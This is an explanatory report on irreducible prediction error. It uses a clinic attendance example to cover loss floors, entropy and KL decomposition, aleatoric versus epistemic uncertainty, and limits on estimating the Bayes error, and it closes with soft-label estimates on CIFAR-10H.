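# Irreducible error: how to tell when a prediction cannot be improved

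## What the best achievable loss means

In statistics and machine learning, the irreducible error of a prediction problem is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the same information. For example, someone who calls heads on every toss of a fair coin will be wrong about half the time, and studying more earlier tosses will not help. On most problems, some of a model's error is irreducible and some comes from flaws in the model, but its overall score gives only the sum.

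More training data or a better method should reduce errors that come from the model, but only new information about each case can reduce errors that come from the problem itself. People have tried to separate the two kinds of error in predicting image labels, text, the weather and the course of children's lives, using a few definitions from probability and information theory.

### Losses and the best prediction

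A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. In a made-up example, a clinic wants to predict whether patients will keep their appointments. For each patient, it has a record x of their age, distance from the clinic and past attendance. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient attends and 0 if not. A model uses x to estimate a probability q that Y will be 1.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which is −ln q for a patient who comes and −ln(1 − q) for one who does not. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The loss is close to zero for a confident prediction that turns out right, large for a confident one that turns out wrong, and infinite if the model gave zero probability to what happened. Squared error is (Y − q)². For classification error, the clinic rounds q to "will come" or "will not come"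 and counts one for each wrong answer, which discards most of the detail in q.

Now suppose that, of all patients with one particular record, 70% turn up. The expected loss of a prediction q for that record is its average over the two outcomes, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The best achievable loss at x is the smallest value this average can take:

L*(x) = min over q of E[ loss(Y, q) given X = x ]

The Bayes-optimal predictor outputs the true probability for every record, here 0.7, so it reaches this minimum under all three losses. L*(x) is the irreducible error for that record, and its average over all records is the irreducible error of the whole problem.

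For log loss, the floor is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 ≈ 0.611 nats. For squared error, it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. For classification error, it is 0.30, because the clinic's best option is to predict that every patient will attend, and 30% will not. Statisticians call this minimum classification error the Bayes error. Some work on time series uses its complement, including *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), which equates the predictability of a series with one minus the Bayes error. That would make these patients 70% predictable.

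The first two floors are the entropy of a 70:30 outcome, 0.611 nats, and its variance, 0.21. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) generalizes this by choosing a loss that fits the decision someone has to make, then using the smallest expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. Two people with different decisions to make can then correctly assign different amounts of uncertainty to the same event.

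### The floor and the excess

Suppose the clinic's model outputs 0.9 for these patients. Its expected log loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303, or 0.765 nats, which is 0.154 nats above the best achievable loss. This difference is the model's excess loss, which a better model could remove.

This gap has a formula of its own. Write p(y) for the true probability of outcome y and q(y) for the model's. Then, by plain algebra,

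−ln q(y) = −ln p(y) + ln( p(y) / q(y) )

and averaging both sides over outcomes that follow p gives

expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, the sum over outcomes of p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ). For the clinic, it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154. By Jensen's inequality, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The entropy does not contain q, so changing the model does not affect it. The average entropy over all records is the conditional entropy of the outcome given the record, which is the irreducible error under log loss. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, proves the same identity for forecasts at any horizon.

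Every strictly proper loss splits this way, not just log loss. A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) sets out the general form, in which expected loss is a generalised entropy plus a divergence. The divergence depends on the loss, and for squared error on a yes-or-no outcome it is (p − q)².

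| Loss | Floor | Expected loss of a model that outputs 0.9 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| Squared error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Classification error | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The zero in the bottom row arises because classification error is not strictly proper. Both 0.7 and 0.9 round to "will come", so the overconfident model's classification error cannot be reduced. But a receptionist who used its probabilities to decide how much to overbook would plan for nine arrivals in ten and get seven. A claim that a prediction cannot be improved therefore needs to specify the loss.

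### One patient against the average

The Bayes-optimal predictor's loss of 0.611 is an average over patients. Its loss is 0.357 when a patient comes and 1.204 when one doesn't, and the average weights these by how often each happens. The model that outputs 0.9 has losses of 0.105 and 2.303 in the same two cases. So whenever a patient comes, which is most of the time, the worse model has the lower loss, and that loss is far below the 0.611 floor.

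There is no contradiction, because the floor applies to expected loss, not to realised loss, which is the loss from a particular outcome. Even over ten such patients, the overconfident model has the lower total loss if nine or more arrive, which has about a 15% chance of happening. Computing the expected loss requires the true probability of 0.7, which cannot be determined from a single patient's outcome.

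### One more fact about each patient

The 70% figure describes the group of patients who share a record. Suppose the clinic starts sending a text message before each appointment and noting who replies. Half of the group reply, and 95% of them come, compared with 45% of those who don't reply. Attendance over the whole group is still 70%, but the clinic can now divide it into two groups with different attendance rates.

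The floor in log loss is 0.199 nats among those who reply and 0.688 among those who do not. The average is 0.443, down from 0.611, and this drop of 0.168 nats is the mutual information between the reply and attendance, given the rest of the record. The floor in squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.1475, and the Bayes error falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

Extra information lowers the floor on average but can raise it for a particular case. Here the floor rose for patients who did not reply, because the clinic used to think they were fairly likely to come and now has good reason to treat each of them as close to a coin toss. The predictor that outputs 0.7 for everyone was Bayes-optimal before the text messages. It now has an excess loss of 0.168 nats because the average floor fell, though neither the predictor nor the patients changed.

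Irreducible error is always relative to an information set, which is everything available to the predictor before it predicts. Catt defines forecastability as the mutual information between a future value and a declared information set. Under log loss, this equals the largest improvement that any method can achieve over a forecast that ignores the information set. Forecastability depends on both the series and the information set, so a reported value is incomplete if the information set isn't named.

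Summarizing the information set can never raise forecastability, and it lowers it unless the summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome. A clinic that stores "near" or "far" instead of the distance may therefore raise the lowest loss that any model using its records can achieve. A forecaster who discards old history may do the same. In that case, forecastability falls by exactly the information that the discarded values carry about the future beyond what the recent values provide.

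The best achievable loss also depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches, and it doesn't always rise with distance. Catt gives the example of a simulated series with a twelve-step season, where the forecaster has only the latest value. That value can reduce log loss by 0.14 nats one step ahead, by only about 0.0004 nats near six steps ahead, and by about half a nat at twelve steps, when the season repeats. A modeller who tested only the six-step forecast could fairly conclude that the latest value was useless at that distance, but would be wrong to assume the same at twelve steps.

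### What a predictor can compute

The definition of the Bayes-optimal predictor also puts no limit on how much it may calculate. This hardly matters for a clinic with a short record, but no feasible procedure can predict some outcomes even though they follow completely from something simple.

The best achievable loss can depend on how much computation the predictor has, and pseudorandom generators are the clearest example. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. In the strict cryptographic sense, no algorithm with a reasonable running time can distinguish that string from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. The entropy of the whole output is then at most 256 bits, because the seed is the only source of randomness. With unlimited computation, a predictor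 could run the generator on every possible seed, discard the seeds whose output disagrees with the first few hundred bits, and read off the rest. But a predictor that can't do this search faces close to a full bit of uncertainty at every step.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines the entropy of data for an observer with limited computing power. The definition uses the program that minimises the sum of its own length and its expected log loss, among all programs that can compute probabilities for the data within a given running time. The expected log loss of that program is the time-bounded entropy of the data. Its length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computing power can extract. For a pseudorandom generator with a k-bit seed and n bits of output, the paper proves that the time-bounded entropy lies between n −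 2 − nε and n + c, while the ordinary entropy is k. Here ε is the negligible advantage an efficient test has in distinguishing the output from random bits, and c is a constant. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines *V-entropy* as the smallest expected log loss achievable with models from a restricted family V. The lowest achievable loss therefore depends on the family, and it equals the conditional entropy when the family is unrestricted.

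The effect shows up in trained models as well as in theorems. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s where a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Given a random starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row determines the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero for every rule. Under rule 15, the loss dropped quickly to its optimum. Under rule 54, it kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computing power. Under rule 30, it did not fall, and nothing in the loss curve indicated that the answer was a simple function of the input.

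The direction of prediction also mattered. With rule 30 run for only eight steps, models reached the entropy floor when predicting the later row from the earlier one, but stayed above the floor for the reverse task. That gap persisted as the rows grew longer.

A flat loss curve can also come from how a model is trained. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on a family of everyday, non-cryptographic random number generators that pass standard statistical tests. Each generator updates a hidden number by multiplying it, adding a constant and taking the remainder after division by a modulus m, then scrambles the result before output. The models learned to predict these generators, including ones with multipliers and increments absent from training. To exceed 90% accuracy, they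 needed about ½√m earlier outputs as context, or roughly a thousand for the largest modulus in the study, 2²².

For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, direct training hardly reduced the loss within 75,000 steps. Tao and Barkeshli got past this plateau by starting from the weights of a model trained on a smaller modulus and, at first, mixing in a few easier sequences, 1% of the total. Someone who had seen only the first attempt could reasonably have argued that the sequence was random. The result is limited, though, because the version of the generator that the NumPy software library uses by default has a 128-bit state, vastly larger than any in these experiments.

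Cryptography provided an example in October 2026. Some of the most widely used elliptic curves, mathematical objects behind many digital signatures, derive from 20-byte seeds that the US National Security Agency provided without explanation for a standard of 2000. To an outsider, each seed looked like 160 random bits. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to timestamps. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the method, an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. He calculates that freely choosing any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates, would have left barely 30 bits of freedom. The published bytes had not changed in a quarter of a century, but a correct guess about the procedure, and enough computing to try the timestamps, removed some 130 bits of apparent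 randomness from each seed.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for the best predictor with the given information, and epistemic uncertainty is due to what the model has not learned. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, trace the first term to the Latin *alea*, for the rolling of dice, and the second to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. They also point out a problem with the coin toss, the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and the uncertainty would then have been epistemic.

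Engineers who assess the safety of structures faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a finer model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. In the clinic, all 0.611 nats are aleatory as long as the record is the only information available. Adding the replies to the record enlarges the information set, so 0.168 of those nats become epistemic for any model that does not yet use the replies.

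*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) divides aleatoric uncertainty into practical irreducibility, which is relative to a chosen model, and fundamental irreducibility, which is part of the underlying physical theory. A die roll is only practically irreducible, since the die's motion is deterministic given enough microscopic detail. The same is presumably true of missed appointments. The formulas treat both kinds alike, which is convenient but makes it easy to go from "nobody could predict this from these records" to "nobody could predict this".

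Even with a fixed information set, people use "aleatoric" differently. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. The line will fit poorly however much data one collects. One school calls the resulting error aleatoric, because more data cannot reduce it within the chosen class of models. Another counts only the error that no model could remove at each input, and regards the misfit as something a more flexible model would fix. This report follows the second school. The Bayes-optimal predictor may have any shape, so error from a bad fit is excess loss. Kirchhof and colleagues note that a practitioner who labels the misfit "aleatoric" may never try the more flexible model.

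The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove is also wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample in which cases come in two types, A and B, and someone tosses a hidden coin once at the start. Each type A label is a fresh coin flip, independent of the hidden coin, while every type B label is the hidden coin's result. The training data are all type A, and the task is to predict a type B label. A million more type A examples would leave the uncertainty at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but a single type B example would remove it entirely.

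That uncertainty cannot be aleatoric, since anyone told the result of the hidden toss would have none. Young accepts the reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other, but observes that it gives up the usual definition, because in practice people who act on an epistemic estimate collect more of the same kind of data. Whether an uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data someone can get. Another ten years of the same records would never lower the clinic's floor the way the text messages did.

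Finally, people may confuse the floor with a model's own estimate of it. Many methods compute an entropy from a model's output probabilities and label it aleatoric. The clinic's overconfident model outputs 0.9, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. The true floor is 0.611, and the model's actual expected loss is 0.765. Treating the model's entropy as the irreducible error would therefore put that error at about half its real size. Bickford Smith and colleagues and Alamri and colleagues both insist on distinguishing the expected loss under a model's own probabilities from the expected loss under the true probabilities, and only the second is a limit on prediction.

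The more elaborate methods do not reliably separate the two parts either. Kirchhof and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers computed aleatoric and epistemic estimates for a wide range of techniques, including ensembles of networks trained on a large image collection. The two estimates should have measured different things, but their rank correlations ranged from 0.8 to 0.999.

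## Why one outcome cannot reveal an observation's limit

Suppose the clinic replaces its short patient record with one so detailed that no two patients have the same one. It includes each patient's exact address, every prescription, and the time of every past visit to the minute. Half of the patients keep their appointments, and the clinic wants to know how many of its prediction errors a perfect predictor would also make.

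Two different worlds would produce the same data. In the coin world, each patient comes with probability one half, whatever the record contains. The Bayes error is 50%, and the lowest possible expected log loss is 0.693 nats. In the fixed world, someone long ago tossed a coin once for every possible record and listed the results, and each patient does what the list gives for their record. The Bayes error is zero, because a predictor with the list would always be right. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives a similar example in which either every day has a 50% chance of rain, or God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time.

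In both worlds, any particular sequence of outcomes for n patients with different records has probability 1/2ⁿ. A test that correctly identifies the coin world 95% of the time will therefore also mistake the fixed world for the coin world 95% of the time, averaged over the possible lists. Adding patients doesn't help if their records all differ. A repeated record would help, because two patients with the same record always have the same outcome in the fixed world, so a single pair with different outcomes would rule that world out. For the same reason, researchers can tell the two cases apart much more easily when they can collect several labels for one image.

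Statistics on reoffending are ambiguous in the same way. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, whether or not anyone can observe them. Its example is a 35% risk estimated from 116 offenders. That figure fits both a group in which everyone had a 35% risk and one in which about 41 people were certain to reoffend and the rest were certain not to.

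### What no method can guarantee

In *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation* (1999), Antos, Devroye and Györfi proved that for any method of estimating the Bayes error, and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution of records and outcomes for which the method's expected error is at least as large as the corresponding term of the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. The estimate may still converge to the right answer, but without further assumptions nobody can say how many cases it will need.

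Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a limit on how well individual probabilities can be inferred. Suppose a method learns from past cases and gives an interval for each new case's probability. The method is distribution-free if its intervals contain the true probability at least, say, 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. This requirement is fairly weak because the 90% is an average over new cases.

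Barber showed that if every exact record has zero probability of occurring, such an interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. This is because the method can't rule out a fixed world, where the true probability equals the outcome, so its intervals must contain the outcome often enough to be valid there too.

This makes the intervals very wide. Suppose every case has the same true probability, let t be the smaller of that probability and its complement, and let α be the permitted rate of misses. When α is below t, the average width is at least 1 − α/(2t). For a 90% interval, this minimum is 0.9 if the true probability is 0.5, and 0.83 if it is 0.7. The minimum does not depend on the sample size, so even a billion cases would not lower it. By contrast, if 1,000 patients shared one short record and 700 of them came, an ordinary 90% interval would run from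 about 0.68 to 0.72.

A better method would not avoid this. Barber also constructed a distribution-free interval whose width approaches the bound as the sample grows, whenever the probabilities can be learned.

### What assumptions buy

The usual solution is to assume that similar cases have similar probabilities. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, give an example with one feature and two overlapping classes, where the true Bayes error is 0.1427. Counting how often each outcome occurs at each value gives no answer, because no value repeats. Averaging the outcomes of neighbouring points, with more weight on closer points, gave an estimate of 0.1426.

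The amount of data needed depends on the assumption and on the number of features, d. Barber lists some typical rates. If the probability follows a logistic model with few features, the error in estimating it from n cases shrinks like √(d/n), so halving the error takes four times as many cases. Under the weaker assumption that the probability changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between records, the error of a nearest-neighbour method shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)), so halving it takes 16 times as many cases with two features and 4,096 times as many with ten.

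An analyst can't let the data choose the assumption about how smooth the probabilities are. Barber notes that no method can produce an interval for one particular record that stays valid when the probabilities are rough and also narrows at the faster rate whenever they are smooth.

One of the oldest estimates of the Bayes error uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts that a new patient will do what the most similar past patient did. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart related the rule's error to the Bayes error in 1967. If the sample is so large that the two patients have practically the same probability p of coming, the rule is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), the chance that one comes and the other does not. The Bayes error for that record is r, the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the rule's error can be written as 2r(1 − r).

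Since r is at most one half, 2(1 − r) is at least 1, and the rule's error is at least r. Also, the average of r² over all records is at least the square of the average of r. Writing R* for the Bayes error of the whole problem and R for the nearest-neighbour error, these two facts give

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

and solving for R* gives

(1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2 ≤ R* ≤ R

If the nearest-neighbour error is 18%, the Bayes error is between (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.18))/2 = 10% and 18%. It is 10% if the best predictor has a 10% chance of being wrong on each record. It is 18% if 36% of the records are coin tosses and the rest are perfectly predictable.

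In the fixed world, the most similar patient's outcome is an unrelated coin toss. The nearest-neighbour error is therefore about 50% until records start to repeat, so the formula estimates the Bayes error at about 50%, although it is zero. The bounds hold only in the limit of unlimited data, and a finite sample does not show how close it is to that limit.

### How estimators perform on simulated data

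Even when similar cases have similar probabilities, estimating the Bayes error is hard. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested several estimators on artificial data for which they could compute the true value. They arranged two classes in four ways, from a pair of simple clusters to nested spheres, and ran about 2,500 simulations for each combination of arrangement, sample size and number of features. They wanted 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range less than five percentage points wide.

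Nearest-neighbour estimates did best overall. To meet the target in all four arrangements, they needed 1,000 cases per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever nearest-neighbour variant was closest to the truth in each setting, and someone with real data would not know which one that was.

The estimates quickly became less accurate as features were added. In the bull's-eye with twelve features and 2,500 cases per class, the best estimator's errors covered a range of almost 15 points. Another method estimates each class's density separately and computes how much the densities overlap. With ten features in one of the easier arrangements, it was typically off by about 28 points and tended to underestimate the Bayes error.

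More data did not always help, because some estimators converged to the wrong value. Wheat and colleagues proposed a new density-based estimator. In one arrangement with two features, its typical error grew from 4.6 to 5.7 points as the sample rose from 500 to 2,500 cases per class. No estimator met all their requirements. Some error is also unavoidable in a finite sample. In one test with 1,000 cases per class, even the Bayes-optimal classifier's error rate could differ from the true Bayes error by nearly two points.

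### Calibration

A model can be well calibrated and still have reducible error. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, with a squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who says either 0% or 100% each day and is always right is also calibrated, with a squared error of zero.

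Likewise, the clinic's model that outputs 0.7 for everyone stayed calibrated even when the text messages gave it an excess loss.

Stricter checks test calibration within subsets. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% fails on the odd days alone, when it rains either always or never. Dawid requires calibration on every subset that someone could choose using the forecaster's own information. With a finite sample, an analyst can check only groups large enough to have a reliable average. Multicalibration is a practical version that requires a model to be calibrated on each of many groups. But Roth and colleagues point out that two models can both pass on all those groups and still disagree about many individuals.

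### Disagreement between models

Another popular check is to train several models, called an ensemble, and see how much they disagree. Let p̄ be the average of their predictions. The entropy of p̄ then splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member's prediction to p̄, so it is zero when all the members agree. People usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic.

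Suppose half of the members predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats, made up of 0.325 nats of average entropy and 0.368 of mutual information. If every member predicts 0.5 instead, the total is the same, but all of it counts as aleatoric.

The second result is misleading if the members share an error, because disagreement depends only on how they differ. In the fixed world, any sensible model would predict about 0.5 for a new patient, so an ensemble would show almost no disagreement although the irreducible error is zero. The cellular automaton experiments by Finzi and colleagues are a more realistic case. Their models made no progress on rule 30, and several such models would presumably all predict about 0.5 for each cell, even though a short calculation gives the answer.

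A more ambitious idea is to train a single model to estimate how uncertain its own predicted probability is. Instead of one probability, the model outputs a distribution over probabilities, which should be narrow when there is good evidence and wide when there is little. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that common ways of training such models do not produce this behaviour.

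The simplest loss scores every probability in the model's distribution against the outcome and averages the scores. For log loss and squared error, Jensen's inequality implies that the model can always do at least as well by putting all its weight on the mean. It will therefore give the probability of heads as 0.7, with no uncertainty, whether the data are seven heads in ten tosses or 700 in 1,000.

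Many methods add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues proved that the false certainty remains if the penalty's weight is too small, and that the model never becomes certain, even with unlimited data, if the weight is too large. They simulated a fair coin and measured the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to about 10. After ten tosses, the uncertainty was zero with a penalty weight of 0.00001 but 7.4 with a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 10, it was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses. The figures were similar for a coin with a 5% chance of heads. The reported uncertainty therefore depended heavily on the penalty weight, which the researchers had chosen.

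Other losses might have worked better, but Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the analysis to losses in general. They concluded that there seems to be no loss that rewards a model for reporting this kind of uncertainty honestly. Some algebra shows the difficulty. Suppose the model's real belief about the probability of heads is a distribution Q with mean m, and it reports some distribution R. By its own lights, its expected loss is

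m × loss(R, heads) + (1 − m) × loss(R, tails)

With one outcome, the best report depends only on the mean of Q, the model's distribution over the coin's probability of heads. That mean is 0.5 whether Q puts all its weight on a fair coin or spreads it evenly over every possible bias, so the same report is best in both cases.

Bengs and colleagues suggested in 2022 that learning about this kind of uncertainty has to be Bayesian, which means starting from a prior distribution and updating it with data. This avoids the false certainty, but the prior affects the model's estimate of its uncertainty and is another assumption that we may not be able to check with the data.

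### Whether an individual has a true probability

Dawid doubts the assumption made so far, that each patient has a true probability that the data don't reveal. He considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer could use the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but the answer would change if it added his diet or exercise. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding every known fact doesn't solve it, because Sam would eventually be the only person left in the group.

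Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would stabilize before then as the insurer added more detail, and no clear reason to expect it to.

Dawid therefore also tries the reverse approach, which starts with a forecaster's probabilities and tests them against outcomes. If two forecasters use the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset of cases that anyone could select using it, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows without limit. This gives individual probabilities some objectivity, but only relative to the information. It doesn't determine the probability for any single person, because a forecaster could change a finite number of forecasts and still pass the calibration tests. No forecasting system is guaranteed to be calibrated in this sense.

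Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks for a forecast to match. He still thinks that forecasts are useful if they pass suitable tests, and that people can reasonably use probabilities between 0 and 1 even if the world is deterministic. In the fixed world, for example, if the list came from random coin tosses, no algorithm could reproduce it, and the only computable forecast that stays calibrated in the long run is 50%.

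*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) offers a standard for predictors that applies whether or not true probabilities exist. To use it, one simulates an outcome for each person by tossing a coin weighted with the predicted probability. The predictor passes if no test from a chosen collection can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones by more than a small margin ε. Suppose half of all patients are certain to come and half are certain not to, but no efficient algorithm can tell which are which. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for everyone would then pass every efficient test.

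How demanding this standard is depends on what the tests can use. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board might see only patients' files and outcomes, or it might also see the predictions, query the program about any patient, or read the code. If the board sees the predictions but can't query the program, the standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, and there is always a predictor that passes without being much more complex than the tests. If the board can query the program or read its code, a predictor may have to be far more complex to pass, under plausible assumptions about computational hardness. In every case, a test outside the collection might still expose a pattern that the predictions don't capture.

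### Reconciling two models

Although one outcome can't show which of two probabilities is right, many outcomes together can. In a made-up example, model A gives 1,200 of the clinic's patients substantially higher probabilities of coming than model B does, with an average of 0.80 against 0.60. If 744 of them come, or 62%, A's predictions for this group are 0.18 too high on average, far more than chance would explain. Lowering them all by 0.18 reduces A's mean squared error in the group by 0.18², or about 0.032.

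Roth and colleagues proved that when two models disagree enough, at least one of them can be improved. If models A and B differ by more than ε on a fraction α of cases, one of them gives the higher prediction in at least half of those cases. That group contains at least α/2 of all cases, and the models' average predictions for it differ by more than ε. At least one model's average prediction must therefore differ from the group's average outcome by ε/2 or more. Shifting that model's predictions for the group to remove this error reduces its mean squared error over all cases by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of corrections the models must agree to within ε on almost all cases.

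The procedure also works on a sample of moderate size. It estimates only averages over large groups, so the number of cases it needs does not depend on how detailed the records or how complex the models are. Earlier researchers had often found equally accurate models that disagreed about many people. Roth and colleagues explain that those models had to belong to a particular class, such as decision trees of limited depth, whereas the corrected models can fall outside it.

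The procedure guarantees that the models agree, but not that they are correct. Two models that both output 0.5 for every patient agree from the start, in the fixed world as well as the coin world. A model with a lower squared error on new patients would refute the claim that nobody can improve on a prediction of 50%. But even if every attempt to build one had failed, the claim would not be proven, because the fixed world would still be possible.

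The models may also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is in this last 1% and has little reason to care that the models agree about everyone else. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. But because there are few people like him, an institution could feasibly send such cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

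## Repeated labels in image and emotion classification

When many people label the same photograph, researchers can estimate irreducible error without assuming that similar cases have similar probabilities. If 30 of 50 people say "cat" and 20 say "dog", a classifier that gives one answer per photograph can agree with at most 60% of them. The impossibility results for records that never repeat, such as whether a patient kept a particular appointment, do not apply here. However, the outcome being predicted is the answer of a randomly chosen annotator, which may differ from what the photograph shows.

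### Averaging the smaller share

A soft label gives a probability for each class instead of a single answer. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error of a two-class problem from soft labels alone. Let c be the probability that an image's label is "animal" and not "object". As with the clinic's records, the Bayes error is the average of the smaller of c and 1 − c, so the estimate from n images is

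(1/n) × Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

The third column of this table gives the calculation for five made-up images.

| Image | True probability of "animal" (c) | min(c, 1 − c) | Average estimate from three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| Average | | 0.112 | 0.078 |

The Bayes error is 11.2%, and more than two thirds of it comes from the fourth image.

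The calculation doesn't use the images, so the number of pixels makes no difference, whereas nearest-neighbour estimates already performed poorly with twelve features. With exact soft labels for 10,000 images, the bound that Ishida and colleagues proved puts the estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. A hospital could use the method without storing patients' records if its doctors noted how confident they were in each diagnosis.

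*Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2024) shows that soft labels can also separate the two kinds of mistake, here calling an object an animal and calling an animal an object. In the example, the best classifier calls the first four images animals. The expected number of objects is 0.52 among those four and 1.48 in the whole set, so the classifier's false positive rate is 35%. The classifier misses only about 1% of animals.

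### Too few annotators

In practice, nobody knows c exactly, so researchers use the share of annotators who chose each answer. This makes the estimated error too low on average, and with one annotator per image it would always be zero. Suppose three people label the fourth image. There is a 28% chance that they all agree, and the image then adds nothing to the estimated error. Otherwise they split two to one, and it adds 1/3. The image therefore adds 0.24 on average, although the true value is 0.40. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for every image, and the estimated Bayes error falls from 11.2% to 7.8%.

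The bias arises because the formula treats whichever answer got fewer votes as the wrong one, even when most people outside the sample would have chosen it. Ishida and colleagues remove the bias by assuming that someone knows which answer is more likely for each image. One can then average the share of votes for the less likely answer, even when that share is above half. For the fourth image, the share of "object" votes averages exactly 0.40, however few people vote. But knowing the more likely answer for every image amounts to having the Bayes-optimal classifier, and the more likely answer is hardest to determine in the close cases that cause most of the bias.

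Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, worked out how fast the bias shrinks without this extra knowledge. It is never upward, and for an image with m annotators it is at most the smaller of

c(1 − c) / (m |2c − 1|)  and  √(π / 2m)

With 50 annotators, the limit is about 0.002 for an image with c = 0.9, 0.024 for one with c = 0.6, and 0.18 for an exact tie. Halving the limit takes twice as many annotators for clear images and four times as many for ties.

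Ushio and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, using a companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, that has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 test images. The new guarantee limits the bias to 0.00276. They calculate that the earlier one allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error of a two-class problem can't exceed 0.5. The formula as Ishida and colleagues printed it gives about 0.42, which is hardly better.

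That is still more than five times the 0.05% error rate of the best network in the comparison. The calculation also wrongly assumes that the 50 annotators produced their labels in the same way as the people who made the original dataset.

### A network that beat the estimated floor

Ishida and colleagues encountered this problem in 2022, when they compared their estimates with the error rates of networks of the time. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two in four ways, such as animals versus artifacts, and tested four networks. The newer designs made fewer errors, and the best was a Vision Transformer, a transformer that works on images instead of text. Its error was below the estimated Bayes error in all four groupings, which no classifier can achieve on average if the estimate is right.

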